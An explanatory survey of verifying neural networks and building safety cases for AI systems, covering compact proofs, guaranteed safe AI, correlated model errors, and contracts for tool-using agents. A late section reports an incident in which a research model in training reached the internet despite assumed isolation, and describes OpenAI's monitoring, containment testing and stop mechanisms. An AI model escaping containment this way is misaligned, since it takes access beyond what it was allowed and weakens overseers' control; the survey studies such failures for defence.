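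In the competition's language benchmark, a transformer converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only the small classifier that reads the list. Each verification problem covers the smallest box that contains the lists for a sentence and its generated paraphrases. α,β-CROWN found a misclassified point in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, although such a point may not correspond to any real sentence. A proof covers a new paraphrase only if its list falls inside the box.

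Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verify individual layers of GPT-2 to determine how closely a simpler, more interpretable network reproduces a layer's behaviour when someone rewords a sentence. They enclose the choices for each word in a convex set instead of listing every combination, because ten words with five choices each already give 9.8 million sentences.

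Their verifier cannot propagate this set through the whole model, so at each layer they start again from the convex hull of internal states collected from altered sentences. For one interpretable network at layer 1, they proved that every coordinate of its output stays within 1 of the original. The proof covers every state in the hull, including states they never observed. It does not cover states outside the hull, which another rewording could produce.

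## Proving properties of large AI models from their parts

Researchers can bound a single attention head or layer of GPT-2. A proof about a whole language model would have to combine results for such parts, as the earlier methods do for the subsystems of a car or a quadrotor. This requires a mathematically stated property, a specified set of inputs, parts with known interfaces, and bounds that stay useful when combined.

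The safety property for vehicles is simple to define. In the two-aircraft game, a collision occurs when the aircraft are a distance of 5 or less apart. Some properties of an AI model's output are just as precise, such as "the answer is the largest number in the list", but "the answer is harmless" is not.

The inputs are also harder to describe. A flight analysis covers a box of positions and headings, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^94 possible inputs of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model may have to run it on every input. The verifier therefore needs a compact symbolic description of the inputs, such as a formal grammar, that it can analyze directly.

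The car can be split into subsystems because its two position coordinates don't affect each other. In a transformer, every layer reads from and adds to the same list of numbers, called the residual stream, so a search for self-contained subsystems would usually return most of the model. But the layers form a chain without loops, so contracts between them avoid circular reasoning. Generating text does create a loop, because each token becomes part of the next input, but the one-step delay makes induction over time valid.

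The bounds are the hardest part. If each of 30 layers can double an error, an error entering the first layer could be about a billion times larger after the last. The actual error may grow far less, but a proof has to show why. Training could limit how much the whole network amplifies any change, but *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that this reduces accuracy too much for the very weak certificates it provides.

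### How an explanation shortens a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation of how a network works to shorten a proof about that network. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network into an algorithm people can follow.

They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network has one attention layer with one head, and 8,320 weights. On average, the networks answer 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs correctly. Information flows through each network along three paths:

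- One path determines where the head attends. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, almost regardless of position.
- Another path copies the numbers that the head attends to into the output.
- A direct path from the last number to the output bypasses the head and has almost no effect.

The brute-force proof runs the network on every input without using this structure. A shorter proof uses the fact that the head computes a weighted average. For the list 7, 20, 50, 33, it checks the lists that have 50 as their largest number and 33 in last place, use only numbers from the original list, and contain at most one of 7 and 20. If the network's output is correct for all of these, it is also correct for the original, roughly because a mixture of 7 and 20 can't cause a larger error than the worse of the two alone. Whatever the length of the list, the number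 of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, apart from a small factor for the ways to fill the list.

Even shorter proofs bound different terms of the output separately, which brings back the problem of incompatible choices. For two functions that share the variable y,

min over x, y, z of [f(x, y) + g(y, z)] ≥ min over x, y of f(x, y) + min over y, z of g(y, z).

Suppose f = 10y and g = −10y + z, where y lies between 0 and 1 and z between −0.1 and 0.1. The true minimum of f + g is −0.1, but the separate minima add up to −10.1, because f is smallest at y = 0 and g at y = 1. As with incompatible disturbances, this bound is sound but pessimistic. The mean+diff trick of Gross and colleagues tightens it by moving the average of g over z, here −10y, into the first term. The first term is then 0, the second is z, and the bound is exactly −0.1.

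The table shows some of their 102 proof strategies, with accuracies averaged over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic, using the three paths | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic, also using how attention grows with the number | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without the mean+diff trick | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic with simplified attention and direct-path matrices | 2^21 | 61.0% |
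| The same, with a cruder bound on what the simplification leaves out | 2^22 | 0.0003% |

The cubic proof needs about 4 million times less computation than brute force and loses less than 5 percentage points. The sub-cubic proof cuts computation by another factor of 16 but loses 25 points. The proof in the last row certifies only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

All these bounds are sound, but they concern average accuracy. The cubic proof leaves about 787,000 inputs uncertified, although a typical network gets only about 13,000 wrong. If the property concerned safety, an attacker could choose any of the uncertified inputs.

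### Errors without a known structure

The matrix that controls attention is a product of several smaller ones. A single pattern, "attend more to larger numbers", accounts for almost all of it, with a strength of about 7,800 compared with 13 for the next strongest pattern. Replacing the whole matrix with this pattern therefore causes little error.

Computing the product takes time, so Gross and colleagues also tried simplifying each smaller matrix separately. Each simplification again leaves a small error, but the proof now has to assume that these errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the total error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the accuracy bound useless. The wrapping effect has a similar cause, since each enclosure discards the relationships between variables that would have kept the next one small.

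Better explanations tended to give tighter bounds. Among proofs of the same length, the bound was usually tighter for networks whose attention was closer to the single pattern, but even for the proof type with the clearest trend, this accounted for only 41% of the variation. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable explanation for why small errors don't build up across layers.

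One alternative is to estimate the typical error instead of bounding the worst case. If 30 errors of size 1 add up, the worst total is 30, but if their signs are independent and random, the typical total is about 5.5. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, studies estimates of this kind, made by reasoning about a model's weights instead of by sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) demonstrates one for wide untrained networks, but it estimates an average and so does not rule out a rare failure.

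Trained networks are harder. ARC's *AlgZoo* contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, and the largest one that its researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk on these networks, Hilton (2026) proposes the intermediate target of estimating a network's loss without sampling, at least as accurately as sampling would with the same amount of computation, though even this can be surprisingly difficult.

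### Larger models, narrower claims

Later work has extended compact proofs to other tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that learned the multiplication table of a finite group, such as the group of ways to rearrange a set of objects. For one network, a proof based on a new explanation certified 100% accuracy, while a proof based on an older explanation certified 0%. The older explanation could still be correct, but the proof based on it had to assume the worst case about too much of the network. The new explanation gave useful bounds for most of the trained networks.

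The largest models in this line of work appear in *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026). A crosscoder is a trained dictionary that describes a model's internal activity at many layers as a combination of a few shared features. If the description's error at layer l − 1 is at most ε(l − 1), the error at layer l satisfies

ε(l) ≤ K(l) · ε(l − 1) + e(l),

where K(l) limits how much the layer can amplify an error, and e(l) is the new error from predicting the layer's effect on the features. Part of e(l) arises because the proof treats each feature separately, although several features can drive the same neuron.

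For a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, proofs built from the model's parts give useful bounds within single feed-forward layers but none for the whole model. In a standard crosscoder, only 30% of the total feature strength at a neuron comes from its strongest feature. Penalising interactions during training raised this share to 80% but also increased the reconstruction error by 20%. The same trade-off appeared in models spanning three orders of magnitude in size, but this is an empirical result, not a proof. So far, useful compact proofs for whole models exist only for toy networks.

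The crosscoder also reads the activity of every layer, so finding the features for an input requires running the model on it, which already gives its loss. The method can therefore save work only if one calculation covers many inputs.

Other researchers prove narrower statements. Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025), in *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, give an algorithm that can prove that a particular text "overwhelms" a model, meaning that no continuation up to a given length changes the output. They tested it only on a single-layer transformer. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a form of zonotope to prove, for example, that the tokens receiving the most attention stay the same under any small change to the input.

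*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) changes the model to make proof easier, for instance by using a symbolic program as its attention mechanism. A solver can then check whether the relevant circuit makes the same decision as a reference program on every input in a declared set. The paper does not aim to verify arbitrary language models end to end. Even such limited checks can find faults that tests miss. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026), a formal verifier found wrong answers from programs that had scored perfectly on sampled tests.

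### Reachability in a learned state

A robot that works from camera images has no short list of state variables. One approach is to train a world model, which compresses each observation into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how each action changes it. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies Hamilton–Jacobi reachability to such a model. A trained classifier marks the latent states that count as failures, and the value function V satisfies

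V(z) = min{ l(z), max over u of V(f(z, u)) },

where z is the latent state, l is the classifier's margin and f is the learned motion. In the experiments, the latent state has 544 dimensions, so computing V exactly is intractable. Even an exact V would describe only the learned model. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes the usual approximation of V by reinforcement learning.

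Errors in the world model can cause a safety analysis to miss real dangers. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives the example of a robot whose training data did not include entering the failure region. When the world model simulated the robot driving there, it predicted that the robot would jump straight back to a safe place. A reachability analysis of this model would wrongly show that the robot can escape.

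The latent state may also leave out something that safety depends on. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) shows experimentally that this can produce unsafe controllers. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, point out that a better filter cannot fix this, because any filter whose only inputs are the latent state and the proposed action must give the same output for two states with the same latent state. If an action is safe in one and unsafe in the other, the filter will be wrong about one of them.

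Mootz and colleagues measure the problem by grouping similar latent states and actions into cells. The overlap is the fraction of recorded safe actions whose cell also contains a recorded unsafe one. They prove that if a filter makes one decision per cell and rejects every recorded unsafe action, it must also reject at least this fraction of the recorded safe ones.

This measure can detect missing safety information, but a low overlap in the data does not prove that the latent state contains everything relevant to safety. In the two-account example, if we ignore the action and the recorded balances fill the square from 0 to 2, a state is safe exactly when its total exceeds 2. If the latent state keeps only the first balance, every safe state shares its latent state with an unsafe one, so the overlap is 100%. If it keeps only the total, the overlap is practically zero. However, the robot or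 manager may later reach the state (3, −0.1), where one account is already overdrawn. The filter classifies this state as safe because the total is 2.9.

Mootz and colleagues also prove a probabilistic guarantee. They collect examples of unsafe actions held out from training and set the filter's threshold so that a new unsafe action passes with probability at most δ. For δ = 1%, this takes at least 99 examples. The guarantee assumes that the new unsafe action comes from the same distribution as the examples. To bound the probability of leaving the recoverable states, they also assume that a backup controller can keep the robot within them. The bound applies to one decision, so with δ = 1%, the error probabilities could add up to 100% over 100 decisions.

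In a visual navigation task, a separate encoder trained only on safety labels had the lowest overlap of the three designs compared, and its filter blocked the fewest safe actions. These results are measurements, and a deterministic certificate for the real system would need one margin for the error in the learned motion and another for how much safety can vary among true states that share a latent state. Calculating either margin requires the true state, which the robot does not have.

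### Guardrails for language models

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) applies the backward reachable tube to text generation. The state z is the model's internal representation of the text so far, and the target set F contains the representations of harmful responses. The tube is defined as it is for aircraft, but without the disturbance, so it does not cover a user who adapts each message to the model's previous reply. The paper builds F by passing harmful text through the model's encoder. A proof would have to define harm, show that F includes every harmful response, and show that the encoder separates harmful responses from harmless ones.

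*GenCtrl* (2026) uses Monte Carlo sampling to estimate which outputs a user can steer a generative model towards. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) applies control theory to guardrails. Methods like these may work well in tests, but learning or sampling a boundary does not prove that it is correct.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A verifier can avoid the inside of the network by checking what it produces. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a family of methods with three components:

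- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system or its output meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

The AI system can remain uninterpretable. If it proposes a schedule for a power grid, the verifier only has to check the schedule. The world model should cover every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate those effects. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on a scale that starts with no model at all and rises through trained black-box simulators and expert-audited models to provably sound abstractions of physics. The latent world models described above are near the bottom of this scale.

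The guarantee can account for uncertainty about the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000.

Critics doubt that anyone can build an adequate world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers formally checked the software of the Perseverance Mars lander, but by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality.

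Dickson argued that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating a human body for years. Nora Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the model has to be sound but not exact. Ammann proposes checking only whether any viral protein can interact with a protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. If none can, the virus cannot infect anyone. The test is conservative, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

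Such a test is sound only if it covers every route to harm. Dickson mentions another route, in which someone uses gene-editing tools to insert the dangerous sequence directly into human DNA. The dispute therefore depends on whether a simple model can include every dangerous route without rejecting almost everything. The answer will differ between domains, because an electrical grid has known components and limits while biology still has many unknown mechanisms, and an analyst cannot over-approximate a route that nobody has thought of.

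Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. This argument is weaker than it looks because an attacker has to predict only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover all of them. The attacker's model also doesn't have to be one that people can audit.

The two sides largely agree that safety is hard to prove for chatbots. Dickson points out that a developer can't know where a reply will end up or whom it might mislead. Ammann does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues consider forbidding only advice that the model "believes" to be harmful, but a verifier would need a reliable way to read the model's beliefs.

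Dickson's final objection is that users of an online service can't tell whether a proof applies to the model that answers them. Cryptography can now help. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) presents layer-by-layer proofs that a registered model performed a given computation, for models of up to 70 billion parameters. The registered model uses simplified arithmetic, so its similarity to the original must be measured separately. The cryptographic proofs also don't show that the result of the computation is safe.

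The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this approach but has changed its plans. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general AI models improved so quickly that training specialised ones for the programme no longer seemed worthwhile. Ammann's programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves £18 million to mathematical tools. It also describes timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" as less likely than before. The first applications will be in cybersecurity, where the specification is often easier to write. An earlier US programme built verified software components that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a crewed helicopter.

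### When machines write the proofs

Proof assistants such as Lean check every step of a formal proof with a small trusted program. Experts used to spend a lot of time writing such proofs, but AI systems now do much of this work. In *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026), even open-weight models, which anyone can download, turned textbook material on probability into formal statements and wrote substantial Lean proofs of them. Lean checked the proofs, but other AI models had to judge whether the statements matched the textbook.

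This second check matters because a correct proof of the wrong statement can look convincing. In the two-account example, a machine could correctly prove that whenever both balances are positive, each account has a transfer rate that protects it. But safety requires one rate that protects both, and the doomed state (0.9, 0.9) has none. Ammann's thesis notes that when machines take over the proving, trust in the result depends mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine.

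Making proofs easier to produce removes one obstacle to verifying neural networks. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features*, the main barrier to scaling compact proofs was that researchers had to write one by hand for each model and task. A machine could instead search through thousands of explanations, contracts or barrier functions, while a checker rejects every invalid one. The machine could also use explanations too complicated for people to follow, so Gross and colleagues' doubts about human-readable explanations do not rule out this approach.

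A prover cannot improve a bound that is the best possible for a given split. If bounding two terms separately gives −10.1 at best, only a proof that uses their shared variable can do better. If the errors in a large model have no exploitable structure, there may be no short proof.

AI can also help build world models. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) uses programs instead of learned weights, so that people can read the rules and software can check them for consistency. A consistent program may still differ from the real environment. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learned models whose abstraction error can be measured. An analyst could treat that error as a disturbance, as with linearisation error, but only if a bound on it holds at every state the system might reach, including states missing from the data.

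## Safety arguments for systems built from many AI components

Developers deploy AI models whose safety nobody can prove. They combine these models with other components, such as tools, permissions that limit the tools, and filters that check inputs and outputs. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why they think such a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. A safety case is a structured argument that the system is safe enough, with evidence for each step.

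### Dividing a claim into sub-claims

Suppose a shop's AI assistant can issue refunds, and the main claim is that at most 1 request in 1,000 leads to a refund that the shop's policy forbids. A safety case could divide the claim like this:

| Component | Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | No refund exceeds the price of the order | Formal proof or code review |
| Order database | It returns the order that the assistant asked for | Software tests |
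| Model | It requests a forbidden refund in at most 1% of cases | Trial on sampled requests |
| Filter | It lets through at most 1% of forbidden refunds | Trial on labelled examples |

A further argument has to connect the sub-claims to the main claim. In this example, it might be that a forbidden refund requires either a fault in the permissions or the database, or a forbidden request from the model that the filter also misses. This argument needs its own evidence, because all four sub-claims can stay true while the main claim becomes false if someone adds a second payment tool that bypasses the filter.

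The division saves work when a component changes. If the shop replaces the database, it only has to retest the database. But a new model may request kinds of forbidden refund that the filter's trial didn't include, so replacing the model can invalidate the evidence for the filter too.

### OpenAI's layers and stages

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as a long-term goal because each new level of capability adds complexity, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

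凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports some of OpenAI's proposed safety guidelines for training frontier AI. Several senior managers review the safety case, and each can veto the training run. A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Developers should also be able to trace every use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading. Otherwise, one faulty model could undermine the evidence for several sub-claims at once.

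In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described four layers of protection: alignment (training the model to behave as its developers intend), isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. A Japanese account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), shows how the emphasis changes between stages.

| Stage | Use of the model | Main safeguards |
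|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers use it | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

A safety review of the model and its safeguards comes before each move to the next stage. The review can't just reuse evidence from earlier stages. During internal deployment the model can reach the internet, staff messages and source code, so a proof that the research environment was sealed no longer helps.

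Some sub-claims are precise enough to test directly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job, or if the control system itself goes down. According to 日本時事新聞, the stop takes effect in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. Evidence for alignment is less definite. It includes tests for particular failures, such as getting around security limits, and replays of recorded coding work, but neither covers every situation the model may encounter.

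### Adding and multiplying failure probabilities

If a system fails whenever any of its twenty components does, and each component fails on at most 0.1% of tasks, the system fails on at most 2% of tasks. This bound is the sum of the component failure rates, and it holds however the failures are related, because overlaps can only reduce the total. Assuming independent failures would lower the bound only to 1.98%. If all the components failed on the same tasks, it would be 0.1%.

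The chances that the bounds are wrong also add, so 95% confidence in all twenty bounds together requires 99.75% confidence in each. By the sampling rule for tests without failures, raising the confidence in each bound from 95% to 99.75% takes about 6,000 tests per component instead of about 3,000.

Redundant safeguards are more sensitive to dependence. Suppose harm occurs only if two safeguards miss the same case, and each misses a share p of cases. If the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss a share

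p² + ρ · p(1 − p).

For p = 1%, this gives:

| Correlation between misses | Cases that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 0.51% |
| 1 | 1% |

A correlation of only 0.1 therefore makes joint misses eleven times as common as independence would suggest.

In the refund example, the analyst can still multiply the model's 1% by the filter's 1% if the filter misses at most 1% of the forbidden refunds that this model requests. A trial on forbidden requests written by the shop's staff doesn't establish that.

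Showing with 95% confidence that one safeguard misses at most 1% of cases takes about 300 tests without a miss. Testing two safeguards together to show that both miss at most 0.01% of cases takes about 30,000 such tests. Assuming that the safeguards fail independently avoids most of these tests, but the skipped tests are the ones that would show whether the safeguards miss the same cases.

With three or more components, knowing how often each pair succeeds together is not enough to determine how often all of them do. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) constructs two cases in which each of three components succeeds 60% of the time and each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. All three succeed together 39.2% of the time in one case and 33.0% in the other. The paper also fits a standard dependence model to samples from the second case. The model's lower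 bound should have been correct in 95% of trials, but it was correct in 36% with 250 samples and only 1% with 2,000, because the extra data narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

Their alternative is to search all the joint distributions that fit the measurements and report the worst. They tried it on four agents that all succeeded together on 53% of 717 tasks. The success rates for single agents and pairs guaranteed a joint success rate of at least 25%, and adding the rates for triples raised this to 41%. Because the agents had run on the same tasks, the analyst could also count the joint successes directly, which gives a lower bound of about 50%. When the whole system can run, testing it directly is better than inferring its reliability from its parts.

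### How often models make the same mistakes

Comparing two models' answers can't expose an error if both give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. When both were wrong, models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

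This also affects the evidence in a safety case when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a judge model overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

Correlated errors also weaken majority voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Every model was wrong on 1.6% of the questions. If errors were independent, this would happen on only 0.003% of questions, even if each model were wrong half the time.

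*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts from three companies' models, now old, on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation between people's errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If the three models' errors are equally large, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent.

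The most direct evidence on joint failure comes from an experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues. Two agents worked in sequence on simulated retail and finance tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Ordinary code graded each agent, so a judge model could not introduce correlations. The first agent always used the same small model, while the second agent's model varied. Each row of the table covers 6,000 tasks.

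| Second agent's model | First agent fails | Second agent fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% |
| Different model, same company | 39.3% | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% |
| Different company | 37.9% | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% |

The association was weaker when the agents used different models, but using models from different companies made no consistent further difference. Part of the overlap may arise because the second agent received the first one's output, but this can't be the whole explanation, since agents that worked separately also failed together. In one design with separate agents, two agents using the same model both failed on 83–85% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. Some tasks may have been hard for every model, but the second agent still adds little protection in that case.

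These agents failed far more often than a useful safeguard would. A smaller test with a stronger first model, Grok 4.5, is closer to the rare failures that matter in a safety case. The published rates imply that the first agent failed 33 of 1,901 tasks and the second failed 113, including all 33 that the first failed. If the failures were independent, the agents would be expected to share about 2. This test used the sequential design, so much of the overlap may come from errors passed from one agent to the next.

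### When components pass their own tests and the system fails

The 2% bound for twenty components assumes that the system works whenever every component does. Without that assumption, the bound needs another term:

P(system fails) ≤ sum of P(component i breaks its specification) + P(system fails although every component meets its specification).

Tests of single components provide no evidence about the last term.

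Components that are each safe alone can fail together when they share a resource. Suppose two purchasing agents draw on an account that holds $100, and each checks that at least $80 is available before spending $80. Neither agent would overdraw the account on its own. But if both check before either spends, both see $100, and the balance falls to −$60 after both purchases. Each agent's plan is safe only if the other doesn't spend from the account between that agent's check and its purchase.

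Giving each agent its own $50 budget prevents the overdraft whatever the agents do, but it also rules out a single $80 purchase that the account could cover. *Agent Contracts* (2026) builds on this idea with limits on resources and time, and conservation laws for the budgets that agents delegate to each other. The alternative is a lock that lets only one agent at a time check the balance and spend. This allows the $80 purchase, but the safety case must then also show that the lock is reliable.

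A component can also rely on something that no other component guarantees. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) give the example of a refund agent that must stay within an authorised limit, on the assumption that a policy service supplies valid authorisations. If the service guarantees only that it returns the latest record it holds, both components can pass their tests while the agent pays refunds on an expired authorisation.

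Bhardwaj and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in their own software, where two adapters represented the same information in different formats. A rule about personal data worked correctly when the software enforced it, but always evaluated to false when the software measured compliance, and the software raised no error. They fixed this by requiring one format at every interface.

Larger groups add feedback, which follows the same arithmetic as the small-gain condition. If each task leads an agent to pass on an average of one or more new tasks, the expected total number of tasks grows without limit. Testing a single agent would show only that it sometimes asks others for help.

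*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, lists group behaviours that do not reduce to properties of single agents, including confusion over roles, misplaced trust, cascading failures and collusion. Testing small groups of components helps, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty components form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and testing every pair can still miss a failure that requires three components.

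### A broken assumption at OpenAI

OpenAI had assumed that models in training could not reach the internet from its research environment, but in September 2026 a research model gained limited access. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. Staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

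OpenAI replaced the assumption with two independent layers of blocks and now has its strongest models continually test the containment. The job also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The automatic stop matters because the 35-second limit applies only after a decision to stop, and people had taken much longer than 35 seconds to decide.

The incident supports using several layers, because monitoring caught a failure of isolation. But a single detection is weak evidence of how often monitoring works, since at 95% confidence it rules out only miss rates above 95%.

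The claim that the two new blocks are independent also needs evidence, because one configuration mistake or one misunderstanding among the engineers could affect both. The tests by other models have a different weakness, which is that a more capable new model could find a route its testers missed. Routes that both the testing model and the model in training overlook do no harm.

### Contracts for AI agents

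Since 2025, researchers have begun to write assume-guarantee contracts for tool-using agents. Most of these contracts govern tool calls, because that is where an agent's decisions affect the outside world. *Soteria* (2026) gives each tool a precondition and a postcondition and adds logical rules about the whole run. One rule allows an agent to cancel a reservation only after looking it up.

ContrAgent, the system that Xiao and colleagues present, checks such rules in four steps:

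1. It turns each tool call into a list of true-or-false facts, such as whether the caller has permission or whether the amount is below a limit.
2. It converts each contract in advance into a small state machine that tracks which obligations the agent has met.
3. Before a call runs, it checks whether the call would make a violation permanent, so that no later action could repair it.
4. If so, it blocks the call and records whether an assumption failed or the agent broke its guarantee.

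The check does not use a language model, so the same record always gets the same verdict. The kind of rule determines what the monitor can enforce.

| Rule | What the monitor can do |
|---|---|
| No refund without earlier approval | Block the refund |
| At most five refunds per session | Block the sixth |
| A log entry follows every refund | Report a missing entry when the session ends |
| No misleading replies | Nothing, unless someone can define a test for "misleading" |

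Bhardwaj and colleagues also point out that some software withholds a tool's result only after the tool has run, which can protect private information but cannot undo a payment. A designer must decide what happens when the checker crashes. Blocking the action is safer, while allowing it keeps the system running. In either case, Bhardwaj and colleagues record the action as unevaluated, because counting it as compliant would inflate the measured reliability.

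Other proposals concern how organisations write and maintain contracts. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) specifies a class of acceptable outcomes instead of one correct answer, so an agent can also satisfy its contract by declining to act or passing the case to a person. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has the agent's owner sign the rules cryptographically, and the system keeps signed records that an auditor can check.

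Combining the contracts of several agents is harder than enforcing a single contract. Bhardwaj and colleagues require compatible data types and consistent permissions. The first agent's guarantees, together with a rule for the handoff, must also imply the second agent's assumptions, and those assumptions must still hold after the first agent recovers from an error. An earlier version of their framework assumed that failures were independent and multiplied the success probabilities. This assumption is unnecessary when the parts are reliable, because adding the failure probabilities gives almost the same bound without it.

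The contracts must also together imply the safety property that the whole system needs, a condition that *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states explicitly. For the purchasing agents, "each spends at most $50" meets this condition, but "each checks the balance first" does not. Such checks work for particular designs, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found no general method for verifying arbitrary arrangements of agents from their parts. A narrower task that it describes as tractable is to formalise the messages that agents exchange and check that the protocol cannot deadlock or give an agent more privileges than it should have.
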